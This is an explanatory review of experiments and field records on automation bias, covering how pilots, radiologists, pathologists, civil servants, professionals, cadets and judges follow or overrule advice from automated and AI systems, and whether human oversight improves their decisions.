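Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students working alone missed 3% of them. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although they could have seen that each one was wrong by glancing at the gauges or map. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all of them. But the students with the aid did better overall, because it was usually right and students working alone missed many ordinary events.

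The table can also be used to compare the system alone with the system and a student together, which matters more for deciding whether to remove the human. Acting alone, the system would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. Students working with it averaged 88.7, a gain of less than one event. They corrected 5.6 of its 12 mistakes, or 47%, but failed on 5 of the 88 events it got right. Some of those five failures may have happened because students were too slow, not because they disagreed with the system, since a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody pressed the button.

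Blind faith does not explain the errors very well, because the students relied on the aid even though they underrated it. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who agreed that it let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts, and her team compared the computer to a team-mate, since people tend to make less effort when they share a job. However, the students answered the questionnaire after the flights, so those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they had just done.

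Professional pilots did no better in a related simulation. According to Aviation Today, nearly all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, then said on a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### When checking is most of the work

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a literature review, found automation bias even in people doing a single task, whereas the cockpit experiments had suggested that complacency was a problem for people doing several things at once. The single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and machine answers that were hard to verify.

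A person can check a gauge at a glance, but a doctor checking a computer's reading of an X-ray has to read the X-ray, which is the job the computer was supposed to help with. Similarly, an official can quickly check whether an applicant has 12 months of insurance, but to check whether a family's hardship is genuine, the official has to assess the hardship themselves. In the earlier incentive model, when verification is difficult, a check takes more effort and is less likely to find the error.

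Lyell and Coiera concluded that automation bias is associated with the mental effort a decision demands, whether or not people are multitasking. However, the studies they drew on reported the bias in very different ways, and few gave the statistical significance of the difference from a control group that had no machine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* later tested their idea and contradicted part of it. Participants missed prescribing errors that the software had not flagged and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong, but neither more complex tasks nor interruptions made this worse. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors. Difficulty of verification remains a plausible cause of the bias, but a lighter workload may not eliminate it.

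### Radiologists and pathologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

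Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but very experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted that the team did not compare these ratings with what radiologists achieve without AI. The fall could therefore reflect both help from the right suggestions and harm from the wrong ones. If very experienced readers working alone would have rated 65% of the images correctly, for example, the right suggestions helped them almost as much as the wrong ones hurt. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to supposed advice, not how they use a real product.

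The experiment also provides evidence of the opposite error, which has received less attention. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists still gave a different, wrong rating about a fifth of the time. If the percentages apply to the 40 later mammograms, inexperienced readers rated about 25 correctly and very experienced readers between 28 and 29. Copying every suggestion would have produced 28 correct ratings.

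A later experiment, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, used a commercial AI tool and included the missing baseline. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with the tool. The 60 cases in the final analysis included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader found 71% of these alone and 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these images with the tool, so the readers seem to have searched a little less.

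The tool's false alarms apparently did not mislead readers the way its failures to mark a case did. On 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, readers gave the all-clear more often with the tool (39%) than without it (21%). If the same holds at a border or benefits agency, reviewers who handle only flagged cases may do reasonably well while unflagged cases go through. Ten readers and 14 cases per group are too few to be confident of that.

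The tool alone would have missed all 14 cancers. The readers were therefore still useful for checking cases the tool did not flag, though they found only about half as many of these cancers as they had found working alone. One obvious response is to have the human look first and see the machine's answer afterwards.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied a different speciality, pathology, and added time pressure. They asked 28 experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were cancerous. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with a working AI model's estimate on the screen. For half the images, a countdown gave them ten seconds.

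The AI made the experts more accurate on average. Their typical distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. However, a laboratory that orders a genetic test mainly needs to know whether the percentage is above a threshold, and the team used 25%. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert crossed that threshold to match the AI after being on the other side when working alone. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The team counted those 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates, as automation bias.

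Time pressure did not make such errors more frequent, as there were 19 both with and without the countdown. It did seem to make them larger, with an average miss of 28 points instead of 19. Experts also gave the AI's figure more weight when they were short of time. Rosbach and colleagues warn that a countdown is unlike the pressure of a heavy workload, and 19 errors per condition are few.

Some of the 7% may not be automation bias. An expert who judges the same difficult image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes give one estimate above 25% and one below it, even without advice. No group repeated the task without AI, so how often this happens is unknown. The experts gave the AI's estimate slightly less weight than their own, which is close to what the team calls a generally rational use of independent advice. Because the experiment compares experts with and without AI, it can help a hospital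 decide whether to give experts AI advice, but not whether to replace them.

### Does the pair beat the better of the two?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected experiments that measured how well people did alone, AI did alone, and people did working with AI. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effects. For each effect, they compared the combination with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

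Because the experiments used different scales, they converted every result into Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ is the average score of the combination, M₂ is that of the better performer alone, and s is the standard deviation pooled from both groups. Small samples exaggerate the difference, and the factor J corrects for this. J is roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants, so with 40 people it shrinks the result by 2%. If scores out of 100 have a standard deviation of 10, a g of −0.23 means the combination scores 2.3 points lower than the better performer alone.

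Across all 370 effects, combining a person with an AI produced worse results on average than using the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combinations did better than people alone (g = +0.64). Researchers who want to show that a tool helps its users usually report this second comparison, but an agency cannot learn from it whether the users improve on the tool's own performance.

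The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = +0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

One team used the same method to test people on several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People asked to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. That is four fewer correct answers in every 100 than the AI gave alone, because people wrongly overruled it more often than they corrected it. People asked to identify birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, better than either managed separately. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. If so, a human check would work best on tasks people already do well alone, but agencies have the most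 reason to buy a machine for tasks people do badly.

The type of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations showed a loss on decisions, where people choose from fixed options (−0.27), as they do when granting a benefit, flagging a traveller or setting bail. They showed a gain when people created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), but that gain could have been due to chance. Neither showing people the AI's confidence nor explaining its reasoning made a significant difference.

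The results behind these averages varied enormously between experiments, and most of the variation remains unexplained. Comparing the combination with the better of people or AI alone is also a demanding standard. When the two score almost the same, chance partly decides which counts as better, and choosing the winner afterwards overstates its performance, whereas an agency has to choose beforehand. Vaccaro and colleagues doubt that journals' preference for positive results distorted the finding, since they would expect such a preference to favour successful combinations.

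The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then, so the figures do not describe today's systems. If the pattern still holds, better AI means that people now worsen the result on many tasks where they used to improve it. Automation bias also persists with newer systems. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review, cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a leading language model showed this bias when the model was wrong.

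### People who never learned whether they were right

People can learn when to trust an adviser only if they find out who was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and found that most gave participants no chance to learn this. The typical study ran one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only ten studies included conditions in which participants were told the correct answers.

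With such feedback, the human and AI together scored slightly above the better of the two alone (g of +0.12), and without it slightly below (−0.17), though either effect could be zero. The difference was larger when the AI also gave explanations, with a g of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may simply make advice more persuasive until people can see how often it is wrong.

None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something else about the ten studies could explain their better results. Only 24 of the 370 effects came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. Berger and colleagues say the comparison is correlational and testing the causal claim would require new experiments.

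If they are right, the pessimistic average partly reflects how researchers design experiments. But many government jobs resemble the experiments without feedback. A border guard who lets a smuggler through seldom finds out, and an official who confirms a wrong refusal learns of the mistake only if the applicant appeals. Feedback can also be one-sided. A judge may learn that someone she released has committed another crime, but not what someone she detained would have done.

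### How far the results carry over

Many participants in these experiments had no reason to care whether their answers were right. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. These workers had no stake or expertise in what they were judging, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and they earn more by finishing quickly. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent in studies where experts did a task from their own job.

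This is a good reason not to apply a crowd worker's error rate to a caseworker. But the bias also appeared in the mammography readers, who were experts looking at the kind of image they see at work, so it does not come only from careless participants. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant difference between types of participant in how well the combinations performed. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reports both complacency and automation bias among experts as well as novices. However, the experts in experiments knew that no patient would suffer, so even they may have been less careful than usual.

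The error rates are artificial too. The students' aid was wrong on 12 events in 100, the simulated mammography AI on 12 images in 40, and the commercial tool on 28 of the 60 cases chosen to test it. Experimenters need many errors to get measurable results in a short session, but this makes human checking look more useful than it would be with a better machine. The very experienced radiologists in the 2023 study corrected 46% of wrong suggestions and replaced 18% of right ones with wrong ratings. With 30 wrong suggestions in every 100, they would correct about 14 errors and introduce about 12. If only five in 100 were wrong and the radiologists behaved the same way, they would correct two and introduce 17. In practice, they would probably overrule a better system less often, but they might also catch fewer of its mistakes. This count also treats all wrong ratings alike, though a rating one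 category away from the correct one may do little harm.

Short experiments probably miss part of the problem, because an hour in a laboratory cannot show how three years of approving drafts affects an official's skill or attention. Participants may also look for tricks, which few people do at work. On the other hand, people who spend years in a job have time to learn which kinds of case the software gets wrong, unlike participants who see 30 trials without feedback.

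Even experiments that score the AI alone show only which arrangement gets more answers right on the cases the researcher chose. They don't show what would happen if an agency removed its staff, because they leave out appeals, the testing managers might do once nobody else is checking, and rare but disastrous errors.

Laboratories have also tested only a narrow range of arrangements. In over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, so the results are weak evidence about an overseer on the loop who lets most decisions pass. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work between people and the AI in advance, roughly as Trelleborg does with its social assistance claims. Those three yielded four effect sizes, which averaged +0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to +0.87, too wide to show whether dividing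 the work helped or hurt.

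## Experiments with civil servants, professionals and soldiers

Officials and officers have training, superiors and professional habits that students and online workers lack, and these could make them more or less careful with a computer's advice. Researchers have therefore tested civil servants, hiring managers, bankers and army cadets. Unlike the cockpit and mammography experiments, some of these studies told some participants that the same advice came from a human expert. This comparison shows whether people defer to computers in particular or to advisers in general.

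### A Dutch school board

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three online experiments in the Netherlands. Each participant played a member of a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. For each teacher, the participant saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting how well she would perform. Half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and half read that consultants had. All of them read that the scores were 95% accurate.

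The scores and the evaluations always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst evaluation and sometimes had the best, so anyone who let her go was following the score despite the other evidence. If people defer to computers in particular, more of them should let her go when the score comes from an algorithm.

The first two experiments tested 605 and 904 ordinary citizens, since Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers. The third tested 1,345 civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other public bodies.

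None of the three experiments found automation bias. In the first, 11.5% of participants followed the algorithm's low score for a teacher and 11.9% followed the consultants'. In the second, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the third, the civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often (4.8%) than the consultants (8.6%). At least 88% of participants in every group kept the teacher with the low score.

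The study could have missed a small effect, since even with the two groups of citizens combined, the results are compatible with the algorithm adding about four percentage points. People who trusted algorithms and consultants equally, but trusted both too much, would not count as biased on this measure. Because the teachers were invented, no choice was right or wrong. If the scores had been 95% accurate, the participants who ignored them might have been showing algorithm aversion.

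Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for "selective adherence", the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. In the second and third experiments, they gave the low-scoring teacher a typical Dutch surname or the name El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3% let her go when she was called El Amrani and 8.6% when she had a Dutch name.

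About 91% of the citizens declined to act on the low score when the teacher had a Dutch name, compared with 88% when she had a Moroccan one. If overseers behave like this when a score is wrong, their check protects some people better than others, and an average detection rate would hide the gap. But the evidence for the gap is thin. It is statistically significant only on a test that assumes the effect can run in just one direction, and it is no longer significant among participants who had read the task properly. The algorithm did not make the gap worse, since it was one percentage point with the algorithm and nearly seven with the consultants, though that contrast could also be due to chance.

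The pattern was reversed among the civil servants, of whom 5.0% let El Amrani go and 8.3% let the teacher with the Dutch name go. Professional training might have made them less prejudiced, or they might have wanted to look unprejudiced to a survey panel with links to the government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the childcare benefits affair is a more likely explanation. The Dutch government had resigned a few weeks earlier over the affair, in which tax officials using an algorithm had wrongly accused families, mostly of foreign descent, of fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm.

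The affair probably helps to explain their distrust of the algorithm, since the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms followed the algorithm's score (6.9%) about as often as the consultants' (8.8%). It is less clear whether the affair also explains their leniency towards El Amrani, because a wish to look unprejudiced would produce the same result. Nobody knows how long any effect of the affair lasted.

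The civil servants were also older than Dutch civil servants overall, with an average age of 55 compared with 46, and few are likely to have had experience choosing teachers. That inexperience does not by itself explain the lack of automation bias, since Ziadeh and Knoche found two studies in which experts showed the bias on tasks outside their own work.

### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

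The Dutch participants gained nothing by choosing well. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), by contrast, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues paid 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany according to how good their choices were.

The team first had 528 members of the public play applicants for jobs and loans. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They also each received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to give back to the lender. Hiring professionals later earned more if they chose applicants who had solved many sums, and bankers earned more if they chose applicants who had returned a lot of money.

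From these results, the team trained two types of AI system to predict who would do well. The "generic" type took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" type ignored both. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from a fair system and a third from a generic one. The instructions included a warning to users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

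The professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's summary of the study, reports this finding but omits how seldom they followed either. Even when a system rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Most would have earned significantly more by always following whichever system they had.

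Even so, the advice changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals working alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic one. The generic system also turned choices against Italians. Overseers can reject much of a system's advice and still pass on some of its discrimination, so a high override rate does not prove that they are filtering out the discrimination.

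The study gives only weak support to the idea of selective adherence. Professionals agreed with the generic system more often when its recommendations matched their preferences, but those preferences affected their choices just as much when they had no AI, so the advice does not seem to have led them to discriminate more.

Adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a job, and in real life users may get no warning that a system discriminates, because nobody may have noticed. The generic systems also predicted results more accurately than the fair ones (about 91% compared with 85%), so a professional who cared only about results had no reason to reject their advice. In interviews, 13 of the participants described pressures that the experiment left out. They said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, seldom learned whether they or the AI had been right,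 and, like the Polish employment advisers, lacked guidance on when to overrule it.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Soldiers may have only seconds to judge whether an aircraft is hostile. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a simplified version of this task to 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and some features obscured. In most rounds, they answered, received advice and then chose whether to change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, who had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. The experimenters randomly varied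 whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it probably contradicted about half of their first answers. If nobody abandoned an answer that the adviser supported, participants changed their answers in nearly half of the disagreements.

People changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an AI when the adviser was described as fully tested and trained, but more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in training. This may be because they expected an unfinished machine to make fewer mistakes than an unprepared person. The description had a small effect overall, and extensive testing raised the rate of changed answers by less than two percentage points.

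Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how experience with AI affects reliance on it. They expected something like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. They combined each participant's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of AI into one index. According to their statistical model, people at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI among people who know nothing about it, automation bias among those who know a little, and a better balance among those who know most.

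But changing an answer after advice can be reasonable. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given them 2.5, so many of them had good reason to take advice from any source. Those who got none right later changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. The top of the curve is also based on very few people, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

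A better sign of balance is whether people changed wrong answers rather than right ones. Among those who had done badly in practice, the share of changes between right and wrong answers that were corrections rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This suggests experience helped some people judge the advice, though people with more experience may also differ in other ways.

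### Cadets at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for soldiers because relatively junior personnel would do this kind of task. They and a colleague at the US Military Academy at West Point then gave the same test to future army officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table shows how often people in each group changed their answers.

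| Description of the adviser | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Extensively tested and trained | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still being tested and trained | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Neither group treated the AI significantly differently from the human. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both. The paper does not explain why its summary statistics give overall rates of 14% for the cadets and 23% for the public, about double those in the table. In both sets of figures, the cadets changed their answers much less often than the public.

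Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It is sensible to consider how well an unfamiliar adviser has been tested, but in this experiment the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other. How safely an officer can rely on such labels depends on the quality of the testing behind them.

The study also counted errors in the easier rounds, where participants had enough information to check the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice contradicted a participant's first answer only when that answer was correct. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, when cadets got 77% right and the public 52%, the cadets followed the AI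 in about 11% of these conflicts and the public in about 35%.

Skill could explain much of this gap, because a cadet who has recognised the tail has more reason to stand by her answer than one who guessed correctly. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this effect, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets rejected the AI's correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, far more often than either group accepted its wrong advice. These figures probably exaggerate algorithm aversion. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so the figures would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct suggestions. The count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant's correct first answer and the participant kept it. The study therefore does not establish whether the cadets were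 better than the public at accepting help.

### Whether training made the difference

West Point teaches every cadet about military technology and working with AI. Kahn and colleagues think this training may explain the cadets' results, but say they cannot prove it. Cadets were not randomly assigned to the training, and they also differed from the public in other ways: 72% were men, compared with 43% of the public, and all attended an American academy, while the public came from nine countries. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the cadets had three more years to get used to AI.

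The cadets scored much higher on the index of AI background, but the index did not predict who would follow wrong advice once the researchers controlled for which group a person belonged to. This is evidence against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. General training in decision-making might still have helped, as might the academy's selection of students. The cadets were also more sceptical of AI, with more of them disagreeing than agreeing that it is on balance more accurate than humans, whereas the reverse was true of the public.

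Defense One (2026) reports that the researchers wanted to test whether the pressures of battle make soldiers more likely to trust faulty output. A seven-second limit in a survey creates only a little of that pressure, and cadets are at the start of their careers. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed more senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, but he studied what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions, not whether they follow its advice.

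### Computers and other advisers

People in these experiments deferred little or no more to an adviser described as a computer than to one described as a human. The two groups of Dutch citizens, the Dutch civil servants, the cadets and the comparable public followed the computer's advice, or switched their answers to match it, at most 1.3 percentage points more often than they did with the human's. The only significant difference among these groups was that the civil servants deferred to the computer less. In the larger nine-country sample, whether people deferred more to the computer or the human depended on how well tested the adviser was. The hiring and banking study does not test this difference, because it had no human adviser.

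An official who confirms a wrong refusal drafted by software might therefore have confirmed it just as readily if a colleague had drafted it. Replacing the software with a junior official would not remove that weakness, but it could limit the damage, because one person cannot repeat the same mistake in 100,000 letters.

However, these experiments mostly measured how people treat advice from an unfamiliar source. In an office, people can come to trust software because it has been right for months, and a sentence in the instructions cannot reproduce that experience. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest this as one reason they found no automation bias when studies of pilots had. Pilots are used to reliable automation, while many of the Dutch participants knew little about algorithms or had heard mostly about a scandal. The two researchers expect that officials could defer more as they gain experience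 with systems that work well.

### Twelve minutes and months of routine

The cadets typically finished the survey in 12 minutes. In the 1993 flight simulator experiment, people needed about 20 minutes with a machine whose reliability stayed constant before they began to miss many more of its failures. The Dutch participants made a single decision. None of these experiments gave people time to become bored, lose their skills or discover that they could usually get away with not checking.

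The tasks also made checking unusually easy. The Dutch participants saw the score and the contrary evaluation side by side, whereas an official may have to open another file to find the evidence against a draft refusal. The experiment could therefore detect people who read contrary evidence and followed the score anyway, but not people who would never have looked for it. In the aircraft task, participants had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, but an official who sees the software's answer first may never form an independent view.

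The cadet study tested only commission errors. Participants could not make an omission error by relying on the machine to alert them, because in rounds without advice they gave one answer and moved on. An air-defence operator might make such an error if the software fails to mark a threat on the screen.

Participants could reject the advice without doing extra work or explaining themselves to a manager. A benefits official who sends back a draft may have to write reasons, may miss a daily target and may be blamed if the software was right. Someone who overrides freely in an experiment could therefore approve everything at work. On the other hand, as in the medical experiments, nobody suffered from a careless answer, so people might take more care at work.

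A trial with child protection workers suggests that people can use an algorithm in real work without automatically approving its output. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised experiment, with a sample of 4,681, in which some workers could see an algorithm's predictions when deciding which children's cases to investigate. Access to the algorithm reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. The workers directed more investigations towards children at greater risk, but did not mechanically follow the predictions. Using a model of what full automation would have done, Grimon and Mills calculate that workers and the algorithm together would use investigations more efficiently and treat groups more fairly than the algorithm alone.

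## Records of deployed systems in courts, welfare, policing and medicine

An agency's records usually show how often staff overrule the computer, but a low override rate can mean either that the software is accurate or that nobody is really checking it. A high rate is just as ambiguous, because officials who change a fifth of the decisions may be correcting the software's mistakes or replacing good decisions with worse ones.

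To tell these situations apart, an agency has to find out what later happened to the people concerned. It also needs a comparison group of cases that staff decided without seeing the software's answer. Otherwise it can't tell whether staff who agreed with the software followed it or would have made the same decision anyway.

### A bail score in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at a first hearing whether an arrested person can go free before trial without a deposit (a signature bond) or must first deposit money with the court (cash bail). A risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. A fixed formula combines these estimates with other information, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, and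 recommends a signature bond or cash bail.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 hearings from a randomised trial of the PSA. Whether the judge saw the recommendation was random, but the researchers knew it in every case. The table, calculated from their counts, shows how often the judge imposed cash bail.

| PSA recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
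|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| All hearings | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's decision matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge had seen it and 69.9% of the time when the judge had not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so the 75.5% figure alone overstates the judge's reliance on it. The recommendation made cash bail more common for people the PSA rated as risky and less common for the others, and the overall share who had to pay hardly changed.

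It is harder to find out whether the decisions improved. A decision counts as wrong if the judge requires cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, or gives a signature bond to someone who then gets into trouble. But nobody can observe how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it affects any system whose decisions determine which outcomes can be observed.

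Random assignment lets researchers work out how many errors the PSA prevents without knowing how many the judge made in total. In a hypothetical example with 1,000 hearings in each group, the judge gives 750 signature bonds without the PSA, and 150 of those people commit a new crime while 600 do not. With the PSA, the judge again gives 750, but 140 commit a new crime and 610 do not, so the judge has made ten fewer errors of leniency. Because the groups were formed at random, each contains about the same number of people who would not commit a new crime if given a signature bond. Ten more of them received one with the PSA, so ten fewer had to pay cash bail needlessly. The PSA has therefore prevented 20 errors in total.

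In the trial, the judge's error rate did not change when the PSA was available. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the PSA had decided alone. No hearing worked that way, so they calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. For missed court dates and new violent crime, the PSA alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge did with or without it, and it would have imposed cash bail too often. A large language model they tested in the judge's place also did worse than the judge, though language models have improved a great deal since 2024.

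The judge overruled the PSA in about a quarter of the hearings where it was available, and the results were better than if the judge had always followed it. This is evidence of useful human discretion, whereas the same override rate in the aircraft or hiring experiments might have indicated algorithm aversion. But the evidence comes from one county, and the error rate counts a needless demand for cash bail the same as a missed violent crime. Some of the PSA's harshness may come from the formula that turns its scores into recommendations. A county could soften that formula without changing the scores.

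### Virginia's sentencing judges

Judges in Virginia overruled a different score more often, and for reasons that a count of errors would not show. Since 2002, the state has used a points checklist to identify people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who are unlikely to reoffend. The checklist recommends diversion, the officials' term for an alternative such as probation or a shorter jail term, for anyone who scores below a cutoff. The cutoff was originally meant to capture the lowest-risk quarter.

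Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges followed a risk assessment tool's recommendation to divert defendants from jail or prison in only 44% of cases, but that the tool still affected their sentencing. Defendants who scored just above the cutoff for diversion were much like those who scored just below it, but they were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer.

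Age explains part of the disagreement. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more previous spells in jail or prison added nine. Judges were nevertheless 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that the judges misjudged the risk. Courts have long treated young people as less blameworthy, and a judge may knowingly accept a higher risk of reoffending for that reason. Researchers who measure only reoffending will count that leniency as a mistake.

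When the tool did not recommend diversion, judges were about three percentage points less likely to use their discretion to divert black defendants than white defendants with similar scores. Across the state, the tool had no detectable effect on racial disparities. But in the courts where it seemed to influence judges most, sentences for black defendants grew by about 17% relative to those for white defendants.

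Overall, judges jailed as many people as before, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also detected no drop in incarceration or gain in public safety. The legislature had wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and automatic decisions might have come closer to that goal. In the published study's simulation, following every recommendation to divert shortened sentences and put fewer people behind bars, but slightly increased reoffending. The simulation assumed, however, that people judges had jailed would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had spotted dangers that the score missed, the simulation understated the increase in reoffending.

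Judges used the score less over time. In the early years, they diverted 45 to 50% of low-risk defendants, but by 2017 they diverted only 35 to 40%. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the tool's first two years and was mostly indistinguishable from zero afterwards. Theories of complacency predict that people rely on a machine more as they get used to it and keep seeing it work well. But a sentencing judge seldom sees whether a score was right, and even the researchers' own, more sophisticated score explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac cite an interview in which one judge dismissed the tool by saying "I also don't go to psychics". They suggest that training and novelty drew attention to the tool at first, or that judges tried it and did not find it useful.

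### How much risk scores change what judges do

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole. They conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on judges, who often override them, and they see no sign of over-reliance. They see the decline in Virginia as a reason to worry less about automation bias in courts.

Judges may disagree with risk scores partly because the scores have limited accuracy. Researchers often measure a score's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffends above a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six bail tools in which the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. These scores are better than guessing but still make many mistakes, so a judge who has met the defendant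 has some reason to disagree with them.

The review describes a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 bail judges, some of whom did better than an algorithm's recommendations while others did worse. The judges who did better were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address was a weak predictor of misconduct. An average override rate combines both groups, so it does not show whether judges' overrides are usually right.

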